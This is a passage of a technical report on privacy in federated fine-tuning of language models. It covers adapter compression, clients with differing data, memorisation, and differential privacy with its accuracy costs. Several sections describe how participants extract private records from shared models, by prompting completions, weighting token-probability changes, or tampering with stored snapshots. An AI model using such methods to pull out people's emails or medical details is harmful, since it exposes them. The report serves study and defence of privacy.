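| Fed-SB | 200 | 7.9 | 78.6 | 11.8 | 77.0 |

Fed-SB was the most accurate method in both tests and sent the least data. On Gemma, it sent up to 230 times less than FedEx-LoRA and FLoRA, a difference that is so large partly because there were 25 clients. It sent six to nine times less than plain federated LoRA.

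These tests don't include full fine-tuning, so they can't measure how much accuracy adapters lose by comparison. The limit on rank may still reduce accuracy, since Fed-SB's accuracy on Llama rose from 75.9% at rank 120 to 77.3% at 160 and 78.6% at 200, with no sign of levelling off. Singhal and colleagues also divided the training data among clients at random, which makes the clients' data similar, and they note that they haven't tested clients with very different data.

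### When clients' texts differ

Large pretraining runs make the same choice. According to *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers typically treat the data as homogeneous because all workers draw on one shared collection. Sarfi and colleagues say they assume this too, and so don't need the methods that federated learning uses against drift. In Covenant-72B, participants downloaded their portions of a public collection of web text. Random portions of one collection resemble each other, so the workers' losses are lowest in nearly the same place. In the example with the two hospitals, both would have their lowest loss at the same *w*.

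The best evidence that differences between workers' data do little harm comes from Douillard and colleagues, who sorted web text into eight clusters by topic and gave each worker one. The model learned more slowly at first than with randomly divided text, but reached a final perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.08 for the random division. However, all the clusters came from the same collection, and the model had trained on all of it for 24,000 steps before the workers separated. Data from clinics that write in different languages, or use different abbreviations for different diseases, could differ much more.

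Other tests found lower accuracy. *HALoS* (2025) gave each worker the lines of one Shakespeare character and trained a small model to predict the next letter. Adding momentum at the server lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, because momentum accumulates directions on which the workers disagree. But momentum made DiLoCo work well on shuffled text, where removing it raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87 in Sarfi and colleagues' tests. The best setting for pretraining can therefore be harmful when clients have different kinds of data.

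Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *HeLoCo*, trained five workers, each on a different language. The final loss was 7.91, against 7.35 when the workers had similar data. The gap is weak evidence of the size of the effect in a useful model, because a loss of 7.35 is equivalent to guessing among about 1,600 equally likely tokens. The workers also ran at different speeds and didn't wait for each other, so the fastest one supplied 58% of all updates and the two slowest only 12% between them. If hospitals trained this way, the shared model would be skewed towards the patients of whichever hospital had the fastest computers.

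The measured accuracy losses in fine-tuning are moderate. *Resource-Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Data* (2025) compares five ways of training LoRA adapters on the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was between 2.7% and 4.9% lower with very different clients than with similar ones, and the simplest method lost the most. In *Decentralized Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), three clients had different mixes of labels, such as 15% of one answer and 85% of the other, and accuracy dropped only slightly. Both studies used standard benchmarks, in which all clients have the same kind of text even if tasks or labels are unevenly distributed among them.

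Fine-tuning on private text is also shorter than pretraining. Judging from the reported batch sizes, the Covenant run must have had around 5,500 rounds, which gave error feedback plenty of time to deliver entries it had held back. The simulated banks needed only three to five rounds. A clinic that sends 1% of its update in each of five rounds can send at most 5% of the entries before training ends, and the rest never reach the model. This may help explain why pruning reduced accuracy so much in the tests of GRAB, where BERT trained for only two passes over the data.

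Pretraining studies report an average loss over text like the training text. A clinic needs to know how the model performs on its own notes, where the loss can be high even if the average is low. In the two-hospital example, the best shared model, at *w* = 8, has a loss of 8 for hospital B but 32 for hospital A, which could have reached zero by training alone.

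## What does the finished model reveal?

Even if nobody could read the updates that hospitals send while training a model together, every hospital would still receive the finished model. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the hospitals' notes, and for some passages the probability rises enough that the model can reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. Sending fewer numbers in each update, or hiding them, doesn't rule this out, because each update is still meant to make the model fit a hospital's text better.

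### Extraction and membership inference

In an extraction attack, the attacker gives the model the beginning of a text and lets it continue. If a training note contains "Call Mrs Keller's daughter on 555-0142", the attacker types "Call Mrs Keller's daughter on" and the model may supply the number. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues, 2025) uses a common strict test, in which the model always picks the most probable token and a text counts as memorised if the model reproduces the 50 tokens after the prompt exactly.

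Membership inference starts from a complete sentence, such as "Mrs Keller's HIV test was positive". The attacker compares the probability that the shared model gives to this sentence *x* with the probability under a public reference model:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \frac{P_{\text{reference}}(x)}{P_{\text{shared}}(x)}$$

If the probabilities are 10<sup>−18</sup> and 10<sup>−13</sup>, the ratio is 10<sup>−5</sup>. The attacker concludes that the sentence was in the training data if the ratio is below a chosen threshold. A bland sentence like "The patient feels well" is probable under both models, so its ratio is near 1.

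### What an ordinary participant can extract

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, tested whether averaging leaves only general knowledge in the shared model, as many people expect. Four clients fine-tuned models of 1 to 13 billion parameters for 60 rounds of 200 local steps, using each text only once. The attacker was one of the clients and saw the averaged model after every round but no other client's update.

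In the first test, the attacker knew nothing about the private text, mainly emails by employees of the energy company Enron, and had the model write 30 texts from scratch. At the end of training, four of the 30 texts from the eight-billion-parameter model contained private details that exactly matched a training email. In the second test, the attacker had the first 80% of an email and asked the model for the rest. Ten of 100 completions contained exact matches.

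Near-perfect completions were rarer. The share of completions with a ROUGE-L score above 95% rose from 0.4% in the first ten rounds to 1.5% in the last ten, when it was 1.0% for the smallest model and 2.0% for the largest. The average score over all of training was 13% for the smallest model and 19% for the largest, so a typical email leaked little, though a few leaked almost completely.

Guo and colleagues also searched the best 30% of completions by hand for phone numbers, email addresses, names, dates and web links. The eight-billion-parameter model had recovered 14 of 84 such details after round 3 and 44 of 118 after round 60. Several of their printed examples are form letters, such as order confirmations and access requests. Companies send these many times with small changes, so the model may have seen the same wording more than once even though each email was used only once.

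A participant can do better by comparing successive models. If a client trained on a text in the latest round, the probabilities of its tokens should have just risen, even if other tokens are still more probable. The attack favours tokens whose probability has grown:

$$P_{\text{new}}(v) \propto P_t(v)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P_t(v)-P_{t-1}(v)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here *v* is a candidate token, *t* is the round, and a smaller *τ* gives more weight to the change. Suppose the next digit of a phone number is either 0 or 7, and the probability of 0 rose from 0.30 to 0.32 while that of 7 rose from 0.10 to 0.28. The latest model gives 0 a slightly higher probability, but with *τ* = 0.1 the attack chooses 7 about four times as often. Weighting by the change raised leakage from the eight-billion-parameter model by 13.4% in the completion test, according to the paper's results section, but its introduction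 gives 21.4%.

### Old copies of the model

Participants can also keep the models they receive. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, found that these snapshots can reveal more than the finished model. They simulated 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each of 700 rounds, and planted 200 invented secrets, such as phone and credit card numbers, in some clients' text. The model favoured a client's secrets most strongly right after that client took part, and this preference faded as others trained.

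The attacker therefore wants the snapshots from rounds in which a victim took part. It can identify them by how the weights changed, because training on phone numbers and similar strings mainly changes the feed-forward networks in the last few layers, while training on ordinary English changes all layers fairly evenly. With a single victim, the attacker found 86% of the victim's rounds, and 82% of the rounds it picked were correct.

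The attacker then exaggerates, in its own copy of a snapshot, the kind of change that unusual strings cause. This makes the model more likely to complete the secrets but hardly affects its predictions for ordinary text. Nobody else can detect this, because it happens on the attacker's computer after training. In an active version, the attacker also mixes the altered weights into the updates it sends, so that the shared model memorises more. Secure aggregation would make this harder to notice, since the server couldn't inspect the attacker's update.

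In the extraction tests, the attacker knew the words before each secret and had three guesses. Against Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the attacker recovered 125 of 200 secrets using altered snapshots and 137 using the active version of the attack. The headline figure of 71% (142 secrets) requires a server that also hands over the victim's updates. On 125 real secrets in the Enron emails, altering stored snapshots helped little.

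Membership inference was much less effective. Rashid and colleagues tested it on BERT with the 200 planted secrets and 200 similar ones that no client had used.

| What the attacker uses | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 49 | 67 | 45.5% |
| Snapshots from the victims' rounds | 69 | 62 | 51.8% |
| The same kind of snapshots, altered | 99 | 74 | 56.3% |
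| Active version | 115 | 81 | 58.5% |

The paper emphasises that the attack finds up to 29% more members, but it also flags more non-members. Even the active version therefore beats guessing by only 8.5 points and reveals little about any one person.

The training schedule made extraction easier. A client chosen at random for one round in five takes part in about 140 of 700 rounds. With five local passes each time, it trains on its text about 700 times. A phone that takes part only once in training a keyboard model gives that model far less opportunity to memorise its text.

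### What lowers memorisation

Guo and colleagues found that LoRA at rank 32 kept the smaller models from reproducing emails, but the 13-billion-parameter model began leaking almost immediately. Three other defences reduced leakage without ending it: adding noise during training, penalising the model for moving far from its starting point, and starting from a model trained to avoid sensitive or harmful output. LoRA, noise and the penalty also raised the loss on the training text, and Guo and colleagues concluded that privacy and learning are hard to combine.

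Training loss is a poor measure of that cost. A model that has memorised a phone number has a low loss on it, so a defence that prevents memorisation raises the training loss even if the model is just as useful. Bossy and colleagues measured accuracy on medical questions instead. They had three clients train on medical question sets mixed with real clinical notes, 30% of which they repeated ten times. In federated training, LoRA memorised up to ten times less than full fine-tuning, with similar accuracy.

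They tested the effect of the adapter's rank only in central training, on a model with three billion parameters. The table shows the share of tested note passages that the model reproduced exactly and the model's accuracy, both in per cent.

| LoRA rank | Notes included once | Notes repeated ten times | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 0 | 50.9 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 51.2 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 21.1 | 51.1 |
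| 256 | 0.57 | 49.0 | 54.2 |
| 1,024 | 0.63 | 49.8 | 53.0 |

Narrow adapters therefore make it harder to recover text from the model as well as from the gradients. This protection comes with some loss of accuracy, since the most accurate model also reproduced almost half of the repeated passages.

Repetition matters even more than rank. At rank 64, repeating a note ten times made the model about 70 times as likely to reproduce it. Each hospital can delete its own duplicates, but it can't see that another hospital holds the same referral letter. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deduplication-while-Training*, describe a way to find such copies without showing the text to anyone. The client turns each record *m* into a number *H*(*m*) with a public hash function, raises it to a secret random power *r*, and sends the result to a separate key server. The key server raises it to its own secret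 power *k*, and the client then undoes *r*:

$$\left(\left(H(m)^{r}\right)^{k}\right)^{1/r} = H(m)^{k}$$

Identical records produce identical tags, so the training server can assign each record to one client. The server also learns which clients hold the same record, and the scheme assumes that it doesn't collude with the key server. As built, the system misses copies that differ by even a single character. Wang and colleagues measured the system's speed but not how much it reduces memorisation.

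Training for fewer passes over the data also reduces memorisation. In Bossy and colleagues' federated runs, where each round was one pass, memorisation rose with every round. In central training, it kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. A federation can therefore avoid some leakage by stopping when accuracy stops improving. But with full fine-tuning, the federated models reached their best accuracy in the last two rounds, when they had memorised the most.

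The evidence that adding clients helps is weaker. When Rashid and colleagues reduced the number of rounds in which victims took part, extraction from the finished model and from unaltered snapshots fell quickly, but their tampering attacks still recovered many secrets. Adding clients would have a similar effect if the server selected each one less often. None of these studies varied the total number of clients while training a large model.

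### How well researchers measure it

Researchers disagree about whether federated training reduces memorisation. Bossy and colleagues found that it usually did, although Llama 2 7B memorised slightly more than in central training. They cite a 2021 experiment by Thakkar and colleagues that also found a reduction in a next-word model with only 1.3 million parameters. Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found no clear difference. With three clients, federated training raised the share of prompts that drew out training text from 3.4% to 4.0% for dialogue and from 2.2% to 2.9% for question answering, but lowered it from 0.56% to 0.43% for summaries.

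The two groups disagree partly because they count different things. Thakkar and colleagues planted unusual strings, while Udsa and colleagues used ordinary text and a plagiarism detector that also counts paraphrases and similar ideas. Udsa and colleagues measured zero memorisation for classification because the detector ignores very short texts and the model's answers were only a token or two long. That result is therefore not evidence that the training text was safe.

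A model can also produce a correct name or address without having learned it from the clients. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one of five clients extract personal details from a model fine-tuned on Chinese legal documents. Using three million prompts with 15 attempts at each, the client recovered up to 56.6% of the details that only another client held. But with one set of prompts, the fine-tuned model produced 5,165 of the details, while the same model before fine-tuning produced 4,919. In a smaller test, masking the personal details in the training text reduced the number extracted only from 2,034 to 2,017.

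Hu and colleagues suggest that the original model had already seen some of these public court documents. Lucky guesses may also contribute, since tens of millions of attempts will hit many common names and dates. Hu and colleagues obtained similar rates from two models that they say had not been trained on Chinese legal documents, but they don't report those models' scores before fine-tuning. Most of the 56.6% therefore doesn't reflect leakage from federated training. A sound test subtracts what the starting model can already produce. Bossy and colleagues did this in effect by checking that their models reproduced almost none of the notes before training.

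### Protecting the messages and protecting the model

Rashid and colleagues tested whether hiding the updates protects the text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails, encrypted the clients' updates so that the server could only add them up, and ran their attack from one of the clients. The table compares this encryption with other defences. Epsilon is the privacy budget of differential privacy, and a smaller value means more noise.

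| Defence | Secrets recovered (of 125) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 62.4 |
| Encrypted updates | 64 | 67.3 |
| Removing recognisable private details from the text | 41 | 55.3 |
| Weakening the neurons most responsible for leaks | 38 | 68.3 |
| Differential privacy, epsilon 8 | 46 | 74.8 |
| Differential privacy, epsilon 2 | 29 | 87.7 |

Encryption made little difference because the attacker worked from the shared model, which every client could decrypt. The small drop from 67 to 64 came from rounding errors in the encryption.

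Removing private details before training was the only defence that didn't raise perplexity. It also protects the updates, since a deleted phone number can't affect the client's gradient. But the filters found the sensitive parts of only 47% of the secrets, and they leave the rest of each email in place.

A federation could also keep the model encrypted throughout training, so that no client sees a snapshot. Rashid and colleagues note that nobody has done this for a large language model because of the amount of computation it requires. Encryption during training also doesn't protect the finished model once people use it, since an attacker can extract training data from the model's answers alone. Even if the model memorises nothing, a client is still exposed if the server can read its gradients. A federation therefore has to protect the messages and the model separately, unless it uses differential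 privacy and each client adds enough noise before sending its update.

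## What does differential privacy guarantee, and at what cost?

Differential privacy can protect both the messages and the finished model, because it uses random noise to limit how much one person's data can change anything an observer sees. Suppose a clinic could train twice, once with Mrs Keller's note and once without it. With noise, each run could produce many different models, and differential privacy guarantees that each outcome is almost as likely without her note as with it.

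Formally, let *D* and *D′* be two collections of data that differ only in one person's data, and let *O* be any set of outcomes. A training procedure *A* satisfies (*ε*, *δ*)-differential privacy if

$$\Pr[A(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O] + \delta$$

An outcome can be anything an attacker might look for, such as a model that completes "Call Mrs Keller's daughter on" with the right number. If *ε* is 2, then *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> is about 7.4. If a model trained without the note would produce the number with probability one in a million, training with the note can raise that probability to at most 7.4 in a million plus *δ*. *δ* allows for rare failures, and it has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people, because otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen person's whole record would satisfy the definition.

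The same privacy budget *ε* protects some secrets better than others. An attacker who thinks it equally likely that a note was or wasn't in the training data can become at most 88% sure when *ε* is 2, but 99.97% sure when *ε* is 8. If the attacker must guess four random digits, the chance of success is at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>/10,000, or 0.07% when *ε* is 2 and 30% when it is 8. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that a budget of 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, though even larger budgets have stopped reconstruction attacks in practice.

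The guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows, and it covers anything the attacker later computes from the result. If the privacy budget covers every round, a participant can't weaken it by storing and altering old snapshots. But the guarantee doesn't hide what other people's data reveal. If the model learns from a thousand other notes that a drug causes dizziness, it can predict dizziness for Mrs Keller too.

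### Adding up the loss over many rounds

Each round of training releases new information, so the developers have to add up the privacy loss across rounds. The loss for one outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with a person's data and its probability without them. Suppose each person can shift a sum by at most *C*, and the developers add normally distributed (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation *zC*, where *z* is the noise multiplier. In the worst case, the loss is then normally distributed with mean *ρ* = 1/(2*z*²) and variance 2*ρ*.

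Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) uses *ρ* itself as the budget. Its formal condition is that the Rényi divergence of every order *α* > 1, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is at most *ρα*. This keeps large losses as rare as they are under the normal distribution, a property that *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) calls sub-Gaussian concentration. The probability of a loss above *ρ* + *t* is at most *e*<sup>−*t*²/4*ρ*</sup>. Setting this equal to *δ* gives the conversion to the usual budget:

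$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

The advantage of zCDP is that the budgets of successive rounds add up. With a noise multiplier of *z* = 1 and *δ* = 10<sup>−5</sup>, one round uses *ρ* = 0.5, which gives *ε* = 5.3. A hundred rounds use *ρ* = 50, which gives *ε* = 98. To bring the hundred rounds down to *ε* = 2, the developers would have to raise the noise multiplier to 25.

Random sampling reduces the accuracy lost for a given level of privacy. If each round uses a random 1% of the patients, any one patient is absent from most rounds, and the attacker doesn't know which rounds include them. Developers calculate the resulting privacy budget with software called a privacy accountant.

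### Whose data?

Differential privacy protects a chosen unit of data, such as one training example or one user. *DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) protects each user in a federation of phones and similar devices. Google chose a smaller unit for VaultGemma, a language model that it trained with differential privacy from the start. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), its privacy budget of 2 applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate unit. The simplest bound for seven copies is a budget of 14, which corresponds to a factor of *e*<sup>14</sup>, or about 1.2 million.

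Protecting the client is enough when each client is a phone, but when each client is a hospital, it means hiding whether the whole hospital took part. That takes far too much noise in a small federation. If three hospitals send updates of length at most 1 and the noise multiplier is 1, the noise in each entry of the average has a standard deviation of 0.33, while the whole average update has a length of at most 1.

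Protecting each note separately requires much less noise but gives patients too little protection. A patient with 20 notes and a privacy budget of 0.5 for each has a total budget of 10. A hospital should therefore group all of a patient's notes and cap the group's contribution. If the patient also attends another hospital in the federation, the budget has to cover both contributions. Even then, the model can reveal facts about the hospital as a whole, such as an unusually high number of HIV cases.

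### Clip, add up, add noise

The standard algorithm is DP-SGD, a version of ordinary gradient training. For each step, the developers:

1. pick a random batch of about *B* examples and compute a separate gradient *g<sub>i</sub>* for each;
2. clip each gradient by shrinking it to length *C* if it is longer;
3. add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, and divide by *B*;
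4. update the model, and have the accountant record the step.

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, z^2C^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping to a maximum length of 1 scales the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, down to (0.6, 0.8). Clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee, because the same text still always produces the same output. It only determines how much noise is enough to hide one example.

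DP-FedAvg applies the same steps to whole clients. Each client trains locally and clips its entire update, and the noise hides the client's participation.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* argues that DP-SGD protects against an attacker who has the model's parameters, while users of most deployed models see only the outputs. DP-SGD may therefore give more protection than necessary to a company that keeps its parameters private. A federation needs the stronger protection because every client receives the parameters.

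### Who adds the noise

A trusted party can add the noise once, after summing the updates, or each client can add noise to its own update before sending it. Suppose 6,500 phones take part in a round, as in Google's keyboard training, with a cap of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1. If the server adds the noise once to the sum, each entry of the average gets noise with a standard deviation of 1/6,500, or about 0.00015. If each phone adds the full noise to its own update, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation in the average is 1/√6,500, or about 0.012, which is about 80 times as large for the same noise multiplier.

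| Who adds the noise | Noise per entry of the average | Who could still read one phone's update |
|---|---|---|
| The server, once | 0.00015 | The server |
| Each phone, in full | 0.012 | Nobody |
| Each phone, a small share, with secure aggregation | 0.00015 | Nobody, if enough phones add their share |

"Nobody" here means that the differential privacy guarantee holds against every observer, including the server. In the last arrangement, each phone adds noise of only 0.012 to its own update. That is too little to protect the update by itself, but secure aggregation hides individual updates, and the noise from all the phones adds up to the full amount in the sum. If a tenth of the phones drop out and their noise isn't replaced, the total noise falls to 0.95 of the planned level. Phones that collude with the attacker also weaken the protection, because they know their own noise and can subtract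 it.

Mehmood and colleagues begin their paper with the danger that clients' gradients leak data, but in their algorithm the server adds the noise after receiving the updates. Their guarantee therefore covers the model that other clients see, but it doesn't protect the updates from a server that inspects them unless the federation also uses secure aggregation.

Choosing where to add noise is easier for small federations of hospitals if they protect individual patients rather than whole hospitals. With three hospitals and 600 patients each, adding noise once to the total would put noise of 1/1,800, or 0.00056, on each entry of the average. If each hospital instead adds full noise to the sum over its own patients, the noise per entry is √3/1,800, or 0.00096. This is 1.7 times as much, but it protects patients from the server, the other hospitals and anyone who inspects the model. Only their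 own hospital, which already has their notes, sees the exact gradients.

### Noise that ruins the model before it protects the text

Feng and colleagues tested this kind of noise against their attack GRAB. A single client clipped its gradients, added noise and trained BERT for two passes over CoLA's 8,551 training sentences. Without noise, the model's Matthews correlation (MCC) was 0.77. The privacy budgets are for *δ* = 10<sup>−5</sup>.

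| Noise level | MCC | *ε* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.74 | 11 billion |
| 0.002 | 0.68 | 2.75 billion |
| 0.005 | 0.60 | 438 million |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 108 million |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 25.5 million |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.37 million |

At the highest noise level, the model was nearly useless, yet the privacy budget of 2.37 million was too large to give any meaningful guarantee. GRAB recovered a substantial part of the text at almost every noise level. The attacker compares the length of the client's gradient with that of a gradient computed from made-up text, then rescales the gradients of its guesses to match.

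Feng and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the small gradients of a pretrained model, which even weak noise can overwhelm. The privacy budget stays large because most of this noise harms training but hardly hinders an attacker who checks for a particular text. If the cap is 1, noise of 0.05 in each of about 100 million entries has a total length of about 500, so it overwhelms the gradient that the model is supposed to learn from. But the attacker can compute the gradient of the suspected text and measure the client's gradient along that one direction. The signal there can be as large as 1 while the noise is still only 0.05, so the text can stand out by 20 standard deviations.

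Noise stopped the curious-client attack by Shrikanth and colleagues at every level they tried, probably because small random errors spoil the close agreement between tokens that the attack requires. But they report no privacy budget for this noise and didn't adapt the attack to it, so the attack's failure is not evidence of a guarantee. GRAB shows how much text an attack can recover despite noise that provides no useful guarantee.

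A small reported budget also needs checking. Rashid and colleagues recovered 29 of 125 Enron secrets with a budget of 2, which should limit the chance of recovering a phone number that nobody could guess to a few in a million. The result could be explained by secrets that appear in many emails or were already in GPT-2's public training text, or by a mistake in calculating the budget.

### What it takes at scale

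Large batches are the main way to keep the noise tolerable. The developers add noise once to the sum of the gradients, so a batch ten times larger leaves a tenth of the noise in each entry of the average. But a larger batch uses each person's data more often, which raises the privacy budget for the same added noise, and it takes more computation.

McKenna and colleagues measured how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model, larger batches and more steps. They trained BERT models with between 4.5 and 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and fitted a function that predicts the loss for other settings. With 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The usual advice for ordinary training is 20 tokens of training text per parameter, but with privacy budgets between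 1 and 10, the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000.

Settings that suit ordinary training therefore work badly for private training. With 10<sup>19</sup> operations, one could train a model with 335 million parameters on batches of 1,295 texts, or one with 4.5 million on batches of 283,061. The larger model is close to what scaling laws for ordinary training recommend, but it performed very poorly at most privacy budgets. Well-chosen settings achieved similar results with 5 to 100 times less computing.

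With data from 100 million people and a privacy budget of 1, more computing stops helping at about 10<sup>20</sup> operations and a model of 114 million parameters. After that, only more people or a looser budget lowers the loss. Loosening the budget slightly beyond the usual range is not enough, because even at 1,000 the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like training with a budget of 1 than like training without noise. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people and a budget of about 10.

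These figures are for pretraining models from scratch to fill in masked words. McKenna and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work, and a clinic that starts from a public model has much less to learn from its own notes.

Google used an extended version of these scaling laws to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. Training ran on 2,048 of Google's own processors for 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences. This comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, and about four passes through the 13-trillion-token collection. The noise multiplier was 0.61, and averaging over such a large batch reduced the noise in each entry of the average to about a millionth of the cap. The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy, in per cent, with that of a similar-sized Gemma 3 model trained without differential privacy and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2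 from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's. The gap is largest on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. Differential privacy limits what the model can learn from any one sequence, so facts that appear in only a few documents are the hardest to learn. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in generated text. On science topics, an automatic check rated an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's statements correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. A hospital would have the same difficulty with rare diseases, because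 the guarantee requires hiding any pattern that appears in only one patient's notes.

Google also tested the models for memorization by giving each one the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it produced the next 50. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages, while VaultGemma reproduced none, even counting near-copies that differed by up to 10%.

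### Choosing the cap

The cap is hard to set. The noise is proportional to it, so a high cap adds enough noise to obscure the updates, while a low one distorts them. Trying several caps on private data also uses some of the privacy budget, because the choice depends on the data. Mehmood and colleagues cite a theorem that tuning can triple the budget spent, so they ran the rival methods they tuned with only a third of the budget per run.

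Their own method, DP-LAC, starts with a vote. Each client trains on its own data and measures the length of its update. It then tries capping the update at several fractions of that length, adds simulated noise, and picks the cap whose loss comes closest to the loss without noise. The client sends only its vote for one value on a public list running from 0.1 to 80. The server adds noise to the vote counts and takes the winner. In later rounds it lowers the cap in proportion to the loss *v* on public validation text, whenever that loss falls:

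$$C_t = C_{t-1}\cdot\min\!\left(1, \frac{v_{t-1}}{v_{t-2}}\right)$$

Mehmood and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients that fine-tuned a language model of about one billion parameters with LoRA for 200 rounds. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and how two sentences relate (MNLI). The table shows accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score about 50 on the first two tasks and 33 on the third.

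| Task | *ε* = 2 | *ε* = 4 | *ε* = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67.7 | 78.1 | 86.4 | 92.3 |
| QNLI | 59.1 | 62.5 | 67.9 | 83.2 |
| MNLI | not reported | 46.3 | not reported | 76.6 |

DP-LAC beat the best tuned rival in six of the seven comparisons. The average gain of 6.6% reported in the abstract is relative, and equals four percentage points of accuracy. These gains are small compared with the accuracy still lost to privacy. With a privacy budget of 2, QNLI accuracy is only nine points above guessing.

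The vote is also the weaker part of the method. When Mehmood and colleagues skipped it and started every run from a cap of 8, accuracy was higher in five of the seven comparisons. The best cap, found by a non-private search, would have raised SST-2 accuracy from 78.1% to 86.8% with a privacy budget of 4. The method also needs public text that resembles the private text, for which the experiments used the benchmark's own validation set. A variant without public text uses a third of the privacy budget to measure the clients' losses. With a budget of 2, it scored 55.0% on SST-2, lower than the best competing method's 57.9%.

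### Hiding the text without a guarantee

Some defences avoid the accuracy lost to noise by giving up differential privacy's guarantee. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes Ghost, in which clients replace every word before training. Most of the team also built GRAB. For each token, Ghost takes the 70 tokens with the most similar embeddings and removes those likely to share its meaning, such as other forms of the same word. From the rest, it picks the substitutes that keep the model's internal vectors closest to those of the real sentence. One news sentence, "The compromise apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations", became "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions".

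The client then trains on the nonsense text, so a successful attack on its gradient recovers only that text. The table shows results for Enron emails, with recovery by the DAGER attack as ROUGE-1 in per cent.

| Model | Recovery, no defence | Recovery, Ghost | Perplexity, no defence | Perplexity, Ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 | 4 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 96 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90 | 7 | 6.5 | 11.0 |

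Ghost lowered recovery to between 1% and 8% across all five attacks in the study, but it raised perplexity by about 70% in these three cases. The drop in classifier accuracy varied widely. On SST-2, accuracy fell only from 94% to 92% for the largest DeBERTa model, but from 94% to 69% for the medium-sized one. BERT-base scored 56% with the highest noise level from the GRAB tests, compared with 82% under Ghost.

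In the same experiments, DAGER's scores were almost identical whether or not 99% of the gradient was pruned. Perplexity hardly changed either, which would be surprising if 99% of the entries were really missing, so the pruning may not have reached the parameters that matter for the attack.

Feng and colleagues also tested attackers who know how Ghost works. These attackers start with the complete substitute text and try to reverse the replacements, for example by choosing the most similar original for each token, or by training a language model on pairs of original and replaced sentences. The best attack scored 29% on ROUGE-1. This is a fairer test than most defences get, but it covers only five strategies, and an attacker with a stronger language model might do better.

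The paper's theorem is meant to show that the real text and its substitute produce very different gradients, but it proves only that the difference stays below some constant. That would also be true if the two gradients were identical, so the theorem doesn't settle the question.

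## Does sending less reduce the noise that privacy needs?

Differential privacy requires noise on every entry that clients share, so an update with fewer entries gets less noise in total. This is the best argument for sharing less, because it doesn't depend on a smaller update revealing less about the training data. The noise provides the privacy guarantee, and the smaller update is supposed to limit how much the noise harms the model.

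Suppose *n* clients each send an update of length at most *C*, and the noise multiplier is *z*. Each entry of the average then gets noise with a standard deviation of *zC*/*n*. Over *d* entries, the typical length of the noise is

$$\frac{zC}{n}\sqrt{d}$$

With a cap of 1, a noise multiplier of 1 and 1,000 clients, each entry gets noise of 0.001.

| What the clients send | Numbers sent | Length of the noise |
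|---|---|---|
| Update to a full model | 7 billion | 84 |
| Adapter from the hospital study | 41.9 million | 6.5 |
| Small adapter | 1 million | 1 |

The average update has a length of at most 1, and less if the clients' updates point in different directions. For the full model, the noise is therefore at least 84 times as long as the update, but for the small adapter it could be about the same length.

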